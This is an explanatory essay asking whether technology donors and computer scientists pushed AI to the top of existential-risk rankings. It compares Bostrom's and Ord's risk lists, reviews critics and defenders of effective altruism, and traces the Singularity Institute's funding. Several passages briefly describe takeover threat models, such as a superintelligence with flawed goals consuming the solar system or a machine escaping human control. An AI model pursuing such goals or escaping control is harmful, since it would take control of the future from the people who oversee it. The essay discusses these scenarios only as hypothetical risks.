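# Did technology money and computer scientists put AI at the top of the list of existential risks?

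## What rose to the top, and who was involved?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A stable worldwide tyranny could qualify even if it killed nobody, but a world war with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could recover.

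Over the following two decades, the people who study existential risks and fund work on them moved artificial intelligence to the top of their list, above nanotechnology and engineered pathogens. Critics attribute this change to the influence of the software industry, since many of the group's early donors and members came from it. They doubt that the arguments for prioritizing AI were any stronger than those for prioritizing the other risks.

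Longtermism, one of two ideas that gave the subject its following, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The case for it rests largely on the number of people who may yet live. *Cause profile long run future*, an introduction from the effective altruism movement, gives an example in which humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, until the Earth's lifespan ends, and after that a 1% chance of settling space and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying the two chances by 100 trillion gives 10 billion expected years of civilisation. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth about 10,000 years, which is longer than recorded history. The argument supports work on anything that could cause human extinction, not AI in particular.

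Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2009 to 2011 and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its classic cause is mosquito nets, which cost little and save lives at a rate donors can estimate. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), a growing number of effective altruists now put longtermist causes ahead of nets and vitamin supplements.

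### The rival dangers

Nanotechnology, in this literature, means machinery that builds things atom by atom. Bostrom feared that someone would deliberately release bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or living matter. The robots could destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it or blocking out the sunlight. He thought such a robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, and hard to regulate, since building it would not require rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. Rival states might also race to arm themselves with the technology, each with a strong incentive to strike first. He worried less about the better-known accident, in which runaway replicators reduce the world to "gray goo", because careful engineers could make the replicators depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.

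An engineered pathogen would threaten everyone if its designer combined high virulence and mortality with long latency, so that carriers spread it before they fall ill. These properties seldom occur together in one pathogen. Bostrom cited an Australian experiment in which researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain with 100% mortality. It also killed half of the vaccinated mice. The researchers published the work openly.

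Superintelligent AI, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people, could threaten everyone through a mistake in its goals. In Bostrom's example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that people, rather than orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their unusual cognitive abilities, and that anyone who builds something with greater abilities gives that advantage away.

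### The order in 2002 and in 2020

Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four groups. The largest was "bangs", sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life, which he listed roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, one place above an engineered pathogen. He offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion.

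Eighteen years later Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put numbers on a similar list. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, went through most of those numbers with him, and a forum writer, MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, discussed the rest. Side by side the two lists look like this:

| Danger | Place among Bostrom's bangs, 2002 | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years, 2020 |
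|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, deliberate misuse | 1 | No figure of its own; part of "other anthropogenic risks", 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shutdown of the computer simulation we may be living in | 3 | Not listed |
| Superintelligent AI | 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pathogens | 5 | 1 in 30 |
| Nanotechnology, accident | 6 | Part of the same 1 in 50 |
| Something unforeseen | 7 | 1 in 30 |
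| Natural disease | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Climate change | 11 (runaway warming only) | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord's total risk estimate is 1 in 6, or about 17%. AI accounts for about ten of those percentage points, according to a breakdown by Fodor (2020), a critic of the estimates. Ord's AI figure combines a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future.

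Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the numbers were his own subjective estimates and that readers of the book need not adopt them. In the caption to his table, he wrote that each could easily be three times higher or lower. His estimate for AI is three times his estimate for engineered pathogens, so on his own terms the two could tie or change places. His estimate for AI is also a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, which is far too large a gap for that margin to close.

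The two lists measure slightly different things. Bostrom's "bangs" are causes of extinction, whereas Ord counted anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. This difference makes AI's rise look steeper than it was, because AI was already near the top in 2002. Bostrom's paper lists flawed superintelligence a second time among the "shrieks", futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but realises only a small part of what was possible. The entry above it there is a similar worry, an uploaded human mind that improves itself until it can take over the world. Bostrom also named machine intelligence and nanotechnology together in the abstract as the new technologies to watch.

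Nanotechnology's position changed more. It fell from first place to a catch-all category that also included hostile aliens and microbes from other planets. According to the forum post *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, nanotechnology was among the most prominently discussed existential risks until about 2010. People then discussed it less, with little public explanation of why. In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after his book, Ord returned to four of the biggest risks: climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI.

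Atomically precise manufacturing may have moved down the list for reasons unrelated to donors. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a review by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when it might be developed. Such doubts would justify ranking it lower, but they do not prove that people did so for that reason.

Engineered pathogens also rose, from fifth place to second. If the tastes of software people explain AI's rise, something else probably explains this one, since biology is not their field. And if social circles can explain why AI came first in 2020, they might equally explain why nanotechnology came first in 2002. Bostrom had presented an earlier version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded to promote nanotechnology.

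### The organisations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000. Its first stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it set out to build such an AI as well as make it safe. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive early at that time, because he thought it would help with other dangers, especially nanotechnology. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

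The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research group at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. It first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and turned towards AI in the early 2010s. Ord and Eric Drexler both worked there. Drexler is the engineer best known for the idea of molecular nanotechnology, so a lack of expertise does not explain why FHI's interest in that subject faded.

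Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early AI-risk community met. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that recommends organisations based on evidence of what their work achieves. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell and makes grants, mainly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The main dates, most of them from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and from Ough, run as follows.

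- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute on 27 July.
- **2002:** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*.
- **2005:** The Singularity Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. FHI opens in Oxford.
- **2006:** The institute holds its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. In November the economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, for which Yudkowsky also writes.
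- **2008:** Bostrom and Milan Ćirković publish *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on dangers from asteroids to nanotechnology, with chapters by Yudkowsky. Participants in an FHI conference that year give nanotechnological weapons and AI the same 5% chance of causing extinction.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong in February, using his posts from Overcoming Bias as seed material.
- **2011:** Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, talks with the Singularity Institute's staff about their work.
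- **2012:** In May Karnofsky explains on LessWrong why GiveWell does not plan to recommend the institute to donors.
- **2013:** The institute takes the name MIRI in January. In April it announces less public outreach and more mathematical research.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. He had meant to write a book on catastrophic risks in general, until the chapter on AI took over the project. Elon Musk praises it in public and soon becomes a donor to FHI.
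- **2015:** In October Bostrom briefs a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.
- **2017:** Ord discusses the ideas of *The Precipice*, still three years from publication, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice.

In 2008, the conference participants still rated AI and nanotechnology as equal risks. Most of the change that needs explaining came in the following decade.

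### Three meanings of "first"

Calling AI the top existential risk can mean that people rank it as the greatest danger, that it gets the most money, or that the most people work on it. AI can lead on one of these measures without leading on the others.

Ord's table is evidence about stated beliefs. The list of problems that 80,000 Hours recommended to job-seekers in 2020 can be read the same way, with some caution. It began with AI, followed by biological catastrophe, nuclear security and extreme climate change. But such a recommendation is also a judgement about where one more worker would help. MichaelA pointed out that Ord's figures cover the scale of each danger, but not how tractable or neglected it is, or how many jobs or opportunities for donors exist. Someone could agree with every number in the table and still give to pandemic preparedness, because a donation seemed likely to achieve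 more there.

A cause can evidently be the most discussed in a movement without receiving the most money. According to MIT Technology Review, GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone, while Open Philanthropy had spent $260 million on the risks of advanced AI since its founding.

The number of people working on a risk is a separate measure, which depends on who hears about the work and who has the skills for it. In its account of 2009, the Singularity Institute described LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. A forum that attracts programmers can supply an AI institute with staff without changing opinion among virologists.

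Something that put AI first in one sense may therefore not have put it first in the others. A rich donor who already fears AI can multiply the budget in a week without changing anyone's mind, while a persuasive book can change many people's minds before any budget grows. Proof that software fortunes paid for the early work on AI would explain much of AI's share of the money. To explain its rank in people's beliefs, the critics also need to show that the money changed what people thought or determined whose views they got to read.

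## Who makes the charge, and what exactly do they claim?

The best-known version of the charge came from Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism. He spent the weekend of 31 July to 2 August 2015 at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, and wrote about it for Vox in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He credited the movement with pushing charity towards evidence and taking the suffering of farmed animals seriously. But he also found it "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests. He wrote that the movement had begun with global poverty and was becoming more and more about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people there told him that global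 poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

Matthews acknowledged that he risked overgeneralising, but wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. Later in the article he attributed the "AI obsession" to intellectual blinders, which he blamed partly on the movement's narrow demographics. After a weekend at the conference he could report who attended and what they said, but not what they had believed before they joined the movement, or whether the programmers among them ranked AI any higher than the philosophers did.

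Matthews also objected that nobody can measure the tiny changes in risk on which Bostrom's argument depends. Bostrom had estimated that 10^52 people might live in the future if humanity settles other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he argued, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. If a $1,000 gift to MIRI lowers the risk by 10^-17, it saves an expected 10^35 lives. If the true reduction has another fifty or so zeros after the decimal point, the expected number is far below one.

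He added an example, which Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. A wizard announces that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if enough future lives are at stake, paying him has the higher expected value. This problem is called Pascal's Mugging.

The merit of the objection doesn't depend on who attended the conference. It also applies to every existential risk, so even if it is correct, it cannot explain why AI overtook nanotechnology or stayed ahead of engineered pathogens.

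### The replies of 2015

Most of the published replies dealt with the tiny probabilities. Scott Alexander answered within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that Matthews's smaller number was absurd by imagining an AI researcher about to start a dangerous program. A tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hit the researcher on the day an election between Trump and Sanders ends in a tie, while he is carrying his second winning lottery ticket in a row. Alexander put the odds at about 10^-65, ten times better than the odds he thought Matthews had assigned to the donation.

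MIRI rejected the premise in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015). It considered an AI catastrophe likely if nobody worked to prevent it, and would have turned to other research if it had thought the risk very unlikely. Part of the confusion came from a panel at the conference, where Bostrom said people had a "low" probability of making a difference. He later told MIRI that he meant the chance that any one listener would save the world, which he compared to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

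These replies corrected the account of what the organisations believed, but Matthews was reporting what people told him. Another attendee, commenting on one of the replies, confirmed that people at the conference "definitely used this reasoning".

Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, directly answered the sociological charge. He complained that people who worry about AI "can't win", because critics call them uninformed if they are not computer scientists and self-serving if they are. He then described the backgrounds of three such people. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and had to switch to making it safe. Bostrom began as a philosopher. Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI, and took Yudkowsky's concern seriously only during a sabbatical.

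The complaint is fair, but a charge can be unfair in its form and still be true. The life stories help Carey on one point and hurt him on another. A man who wants to build AI gains little by deciding that it may kill everyone, so self-interest is a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's or Russell's fear of it. Yet both were working on AI, or hoping to, before they came to fear it, as one would expect if people see the greatest danger in the field they know.

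One commenter on Carey's reply noted that animal activists and anti-poverty campaigners could be called self-serving in the same way, since many of them also started out in the cause they now recommend. The commenter also recalled that some people had moved into computer science from other fields because they believed in the risk. If many did, computer scientists would appear unusually worried about AI in a survey even though their profession had not caused the worry.

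Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015). They said that members focused on AI were a minority and that nobody could defend calling poverty a rounding error. They pointed out that just before the panel Matthews criticised, the audience had heard a talk by Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy. They accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed more diversity. Their reply makes the movement of 2015 look less one-sided than it did in Vox, but it doesn't explain why the minority had settled on AI.

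### The potato farmers

The sharpest short version of the charge came from an anonymous commenter on the fringe of the movement, who knew many effective altruists but had never been "completely sold". The commenter found it convenient that one of humanity's biggest problems was computers, and that the remedy was to take a comfortable job in Silicon Valley and donate some of the salary to AI risk groups. The commenter suspected that if the trendy jobs were in potato farming, some effective altruists would be warning about "the growing threat of tubers". The commenter did not think the arguments about AI were plainly wrong, and only wanted to know why the agenda fitted the members' hobbies so neatly.

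A defender gave three answers. First, most of the best-known people who worried about AI were not primarily computer scientists, and a surprising number were physicists. Second, important technologies tend to be both dangerous and well paid to work on, so the two beliefs that the commenter found suspicious together may share an innocent cause. Third, the belief that faster progress in AI endangers everyone is a very poor excuse for an AI researcher who wants to feel good about his job.

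The last answer works for AI researchers but much less well for the people the commenter had in mind. A programmer at an online retailer, who does not build advanced AI, can believe that it threatens humanity, keep his job, donate part of his pay and think his profession matters most. The first answer rests on a fact that somebody could check, but a list of well-known people who worry about AI would not settle what the membership was like.

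### Scholars and campaigners

Later critics extended the charge from a movement's blind spot to the whole AI industry. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL ideologies. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping movements that hope to remake humanity through technology, and Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies to early twentieth-century eugenics.

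Their evidence consists largely of shared ideas and personal ties. *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion published by Truthdig, uses the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and has close links to both Rationalists and effective altruists. Such ties show that people met the same ideas in the same circles, but not whether someone accepted an idea because of those circles or because of the argument for it.

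As Globaia notes in an outline of the paper, its claim is about the ideologies that drive the race to build AGI. It does not explain AI's rank among the risks. A common ancestry might account for both the wish to build such a machine and the fear of it, but it would not explain why the fear of AI outgrew the fear of nanotechnology, which the same circles also discussed.

Torres, in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, dates the movement to the early 1990s and its enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. On that chronology, the ideas had existed for two decades before the industry's most powerful people took them up. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, instead writes that longtermism "originates in Silicon Valley", and objects to the usual account of it as a late form of effective altruism. A Silicon Valley origin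 is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's career at Oxford, or with the Singularity Institute's first years near Atlanta.

Other critics think effective altruism's leaders put AI first from the beginning, rather than coming to it later. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, disputes the common belief that the movement is about global poverty. She distinguishes a public-facing effective altruism, which talks about poverty, from a core that cares about existential risk. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the movement of deception in *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a Techdirt article that cites old forum posts as evidence. In one from 2011, a leading member of the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can recommended talking about "lives saved" in public while letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". In another from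 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that only "sending money to Africa" could serve as the movement's public face.

The posts are good evidence that some leaders wanted to keep AI in the background. They are weaker evidence for Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors, because several of the people she quotes were not founders. The posts also concern how leaders presented a belief, not how they came to hold it. One piece of her evidence even supports the other side. In 2012 the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, observed that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animals and were then often convinced by the arguments about existential risk.

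If Weiss-Blatt's dates are correct, Matthews was wrong about the cause, because the leaders already held their conviction before the software workers joined.

The most careful evidence comes from Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. They combined three studies, each with dozens of interviews, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells and AI safety. For the AI safety study, Taillandier had interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The team added 15 interviews to these. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists choose causes and justify them.

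This supports Matthews less than it seems to, because the expertise in question is seldom computer science. One interviewee said that none of the main advocates of the movement's causes had an academic or professional background in them: hedge fund people started GiveWell, philosophers started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky left school early. Taillandier and colleagues found the same confidence in outsiders' rankings when effective altruists dealt with tropical diseases, which have nothing to do with software. They describe a habit of trusting one's own calculations over a profession's, which would not lead people to AI in particular.

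Two of their interviews contradict the simple version of the charge. A graduate student in computer science had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the lives of possible future people count. A computer science professor said that if he worked on AI safety, he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students. We can't tell from two interviews what most computer scientists thought, but they do show that knowing the field could make a person more sceptical, and that in at least one department funding discouraged work on AI safety.

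AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for public control of automated systems, gives a blunter account of motive. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that longtermism and effective altruism attract powerful supporters and "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. They argue that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses" on risks that cost companies nothing in the near term, since profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

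As evidence, they cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research and the same funder's fellowship programme, which placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. The money shows the funder's priorities. The fellowship shows access, but not what Katz advised or whether Heinrich changed his position. They also assert a motive with the word "conveniently", but the fact that a belief would suit a company doesn't prove that anyone held or funded it for that reason. Weiss-Blatt, who also criticises the movement, objects that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing and for civil and criminal liability for AI developers, policies that would hardly suit the industry.

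Loi and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Calculations about the far future may be biased towards dangers with short causal chains, such as a machine that escapes control, over dangers with long ones, such as a slow decay of human rights and democracy that leaves humanity unable to cooperate against a threat. They acknowledge that empirical research is needed to show how common this bias is.

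The newest version of the charge has the most data. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) write that AI safety displaced research on present harms "through political and monetary influence". They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

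Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro classified research on harms to people and groups as ethics. Abstracts also don't record who paid for the work. For their claim about influence, the two rely on earlier scholarship, including a study by Ahmed and colleagues that describes AI safety as a community with overlapping sources of funds. But unlike most of the other critics, Silva and Oduro state in advance which results would prove their expectations wrong.

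### Four mechanisms

The accusation that the founders, members and donors put AI first covers at least four different processes, any of which could be real without the others.

The potato joke is about familiarity, the tendency to see the greatest danger, or the best remedy, in the field one knows. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has a variant: technology billionaires imagine ruthless machines because they project their own conduct onto them. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander replied that a resemblance between two things is no argument that one of them will never exist. A programmer might also have excellent reasons to fear AI and still overrate programming as the way to deal with it. Familiarity should affect people in every field, so that biologists overrate pathogens just as programmers overrate AI.

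Recruitment happens when a cause draws its members from one profession and people then mistake the members' shared views for a consensus. If a forum attracts programmers who already worry about AI, worry will appear to grow as the forum does, even if nobody changes their mind. Matthews's phrase about people who "convinced each other" mixes recruitment with persuasion inside the group. Chance may also have mattered a good deal at the start. In the post *anormative's quick takes*, an effective altruist calls it plausible that the movement would have had a different social makeup if a few moments in its history had gone differently.

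Donor selection acts on ideas rather than people. Researchers propose many ideas, rich backers fund the ones they like, and the rest disappear for lack of money even if they were equally good. The researchers may be sincere. Donor selection is the hardest of the four to demonstrate because it requires evidence about proposals that nobody funded.

Amplification is the most modest claim. It holds that money made an existing conviction more widespread, visible and respectable. Torres dates the movement to the 1990s and its power to about 2015 onward, which fits amplification better than donor selection. Silva and Oduro's "monetary influence" could mean either.

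The rival account is that people found the arguments persuasive, whatever their profession. MIRI and Carey both defend essentially this view, and some individual cases fit it. In Boing Boing's *Effective Altruism bogged down in semantic games*, a discussion of Matthews's article, one researcher said he had judged that another danger would not easily reach extinction levels, then went through the reasons for concern about AI, and only after that made AI safety his main work. People sometimes misjudge their own reasons, so stories like his are weaker evidence than a pattern across many people would be.

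Each account makes a prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Account | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | People in computing rank AI higher than equally educated peers who have met the same arguments | They rank it the same or lower |
| Recruitment | AI rises as people from computing join, and its lead shrinks if every profession gets equal weight | Long-standing members changed their minds, or the lead survives the reweighting |
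| Donor selection | Money comes before the research on AI, or redirects researchers who were studying something else | Researchers chose AI before the money came, or chose it with money they could spend on anything |
| Amplification | The conviction comes first, and staff, publications and press coverage grow after large gifts | The growth came before the gifts, or equally well-funded causes did not grow |
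| Persuasion | People from many professions rank AI higher after meeting the arguments, including people with no job or grant at stake | Only people with ties to computing or to the donors change their ranking |

Some of these results would fit more than one account. Persuasion and amplification can easily occur together, as when an argument convinces a few people and one of them is rich enough to bring it to many more. An unsound argument can also persuade people, so evidence of persuasion would not settle whether AI deserves its rank.

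The familiarity and persuasion accounts are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because some people changed careers. A survey that finds more fear of AI among programmers supports the familiarity account only if they became programmers before they came to fear AI. To separate the two accounts, the survey would have to ask respondents what they had studied and feared before anyone told them about AI risk.

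## Who paid for the Singularity Institute, and what did they want?

Brian Atkins, one of the Singularity Institute's three founders, was an internet entrepreneur, so the institute may have had technology money from the start. This description of him comes from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute at the time. Atkins and Yudkowsky met on the Extropy chat list, where transhumanists discussed the future, and both had taken part for several years before they founded the institute in July 2000. We can't tell from the vague label "internet entrepreneur" how Atkins made his money or how much of it he gave away.

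### An institute meant to build AI

The founders wanted to bring about superintelligence. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky had published "The Plan to Singularity", the singularity being the moment when machines more intelligent than people begin to remake the world. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, it announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status*). In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list that supporters could now donate by cheque or PayPal. Peter Thiel, PayPal's co-founder, became the institute's best-known backer almost five years later.

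That July the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for building such a machine. It shelved the project within a year because it had decided that a new language would not help people who did not yet understand the theory.

The institute had little money, and a fundraising drive in 2004 raised $35,000 in about three months. The best guide to these years is *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011). Reinhart was wondering whether to donate, so he downloaded the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. For 2002 to 2004 the institute filed the short version of Form 990 (the annual tax return for American charities), which is meant for small organisations. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005, and according to the returns, no public funds went into these grants because he was also an officer. This suggests a private backer, and Atkins is the obvious candidate, though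 Reinhart named nobody.

According to the Wikipedia text in *Yudkowsky*, the other early donors were mostly "transhumanists and futurists" who considered rogue AI a greater threat to humanity than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons, and beneficial AI one of the most helpful technologies anyone could develop. If so, a small group of donors already ranked AI first by 2005, when Bostrom's published list still had nanotechnology at the top and before the institute had a famous backer. This account comes from an unnamed Wikipedia contributor who seems to have liked the institute, not from a survey of donors. But it explains how people could fund both warnings about AI and a project to build it, because they thought somebody would build it anyway and wanted the first one to be friendly.

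In February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived.

### The change of mind

Timelines dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He later called this his "naturalistic awakening". If a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out for itself what is right, the best plan is to build one as soon as possible, because people it could have saved will die during any delay. But if it will pursue whatever goals its makers happened to give it, building one quickly could kill everyone, so the makers have to get the goals right first.

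Yudkowsky's publications show his concern about AI growing. In June 2001 the institute released *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length work on designing a benevolent machine. It also issued safety guidelines for AI, modelled on the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Thiel was the institute's most prominent donor, but his first matching drive opened on 20 December 2005, too late to have prompted any of this work, and Tallinn arrived even later.

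Atkins is harder to rule out, because he was there throughout. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the founders discussed the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence before they set up the institute. But that account was written with five years of hindsight, and the founding documents are much more optimistic. Neither Timelines nor Reinhart connects the change to a donor, and on the evidence they give, it most likely happened because Yudkowsky thought about the problem for longer.

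The institute still wanted to build AI after he became afraid of it. Timelines collected the statements of purpose that the institute gave on its tax returns, and these changed over the years roughly as follows.

| Years | Purpose stated on the tax return |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly AI that improves itself |
| 2007–2009 | Develop a safe, stable, self-modifying general AI, and foster a community of researchers |
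| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise raise humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

Outsiders could think the Singularity Institute wanted to reduce the risks of AI or to build a friendly AI itself. In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the mission as lowering the risks of AI. Eight months later, in a conversation with the institute's staff published by Open Philanthropy (2011), GiveWell discussed the value of creating a friendly AI before somebody else created an unfriendly one, and doubted that the institute's work would help. Both descriptions were fair at the time. By 2024 the institute, renamed MIRI, no longer aimed to build AI and was trying to persuade the major powers to halt development of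 the most advanced AI.

Yudkowsky became worried about AI in the institute's first few years, when it had little money. The institute gave up its plan to build AI over a much longer period, during which Thiel was one of its main supporters.

### Thiel's gifts

Thiel began by matching other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, for two months from December 2005, and the drive reached that limit. He joined the institute's board of advisors in February 2006 and, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, helped the institute start its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

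A second drive followed in May 2007, with a target of $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) named Thiel as its backer. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which copies a later Wikipedia article, credits him with $200,000, half of the matching money. Reinhart found only $125,000 from him for that year. Both figures could be right, because a donor who matches gifts pays only as they arrive, and part of the money may have come in a different year.

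According to Reinhart's figures, most of the institute's donations in 2007 came from three gifts: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel gave about 39% of this $323,000, and a somewhat smaller share of all donations. If he paid the full $200,000 that year, his share of the large gifts would have been about half. Either way he was the biggest donor, but the institute also relied heavily on others.

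The Singularity Institute depended on a few large donors. Reinhart had expected a broad base of small donors but found that Thiel and several others provided most of the revenue. The institute could not have lost many of them, because its savings would not have covered a year's spending. In 2009 it also lost $118,803 to theft, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. In the comments below Reinhart's article, a fundraiser for the institute pointed out that its Facebook donation page had raised $9,606, which ranked it roughly 350th among causes on the site.

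For later years ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has extracted the figures from the tax returns.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,584,114 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $5,846,451 |
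| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $25,771,321 |

(In 2014 and 2021 contributions exceed revenue because the institute lost money on assets it sold.)

Thiel supported the institute until 2015, and the Thiel Foundation gave it $1,627,000 in total. Even if all of that had arrived between 2010 and 2015, it would have made up 20% of the institute's revenue for those six years, or 25% of its contributions. The true share was probably lower because some of his gifts came earlier, though it could be higher if he also gave in his own name and the total leaves those gifts out. The institute needed him less as it grew. Between 2010 and 2012, 17% to 30% of its revenue came from its programmes, mainly the Summit, which charged for registration and took sponsors.

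What Thiel thought he was paying for is a separate question. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (Fight Aging!, 2007) reprinted the 2007 appeal, which presented powerful AI as both "the opportunity and the risk". According to Boing Boing, the money was for research to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems". Anyone who read the appeal knew that the institute saw a danger and also meant to build something.

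In the years just after Thiel arrived, the institute moved closer to building AI. In 2007 it made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source project to create a general AI. It later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That October he published an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". There is no sign that Thiel asked for Goertzel's appointment, but if his money influenced the institute's direction in those years, the timing suggests it was towards building AI.

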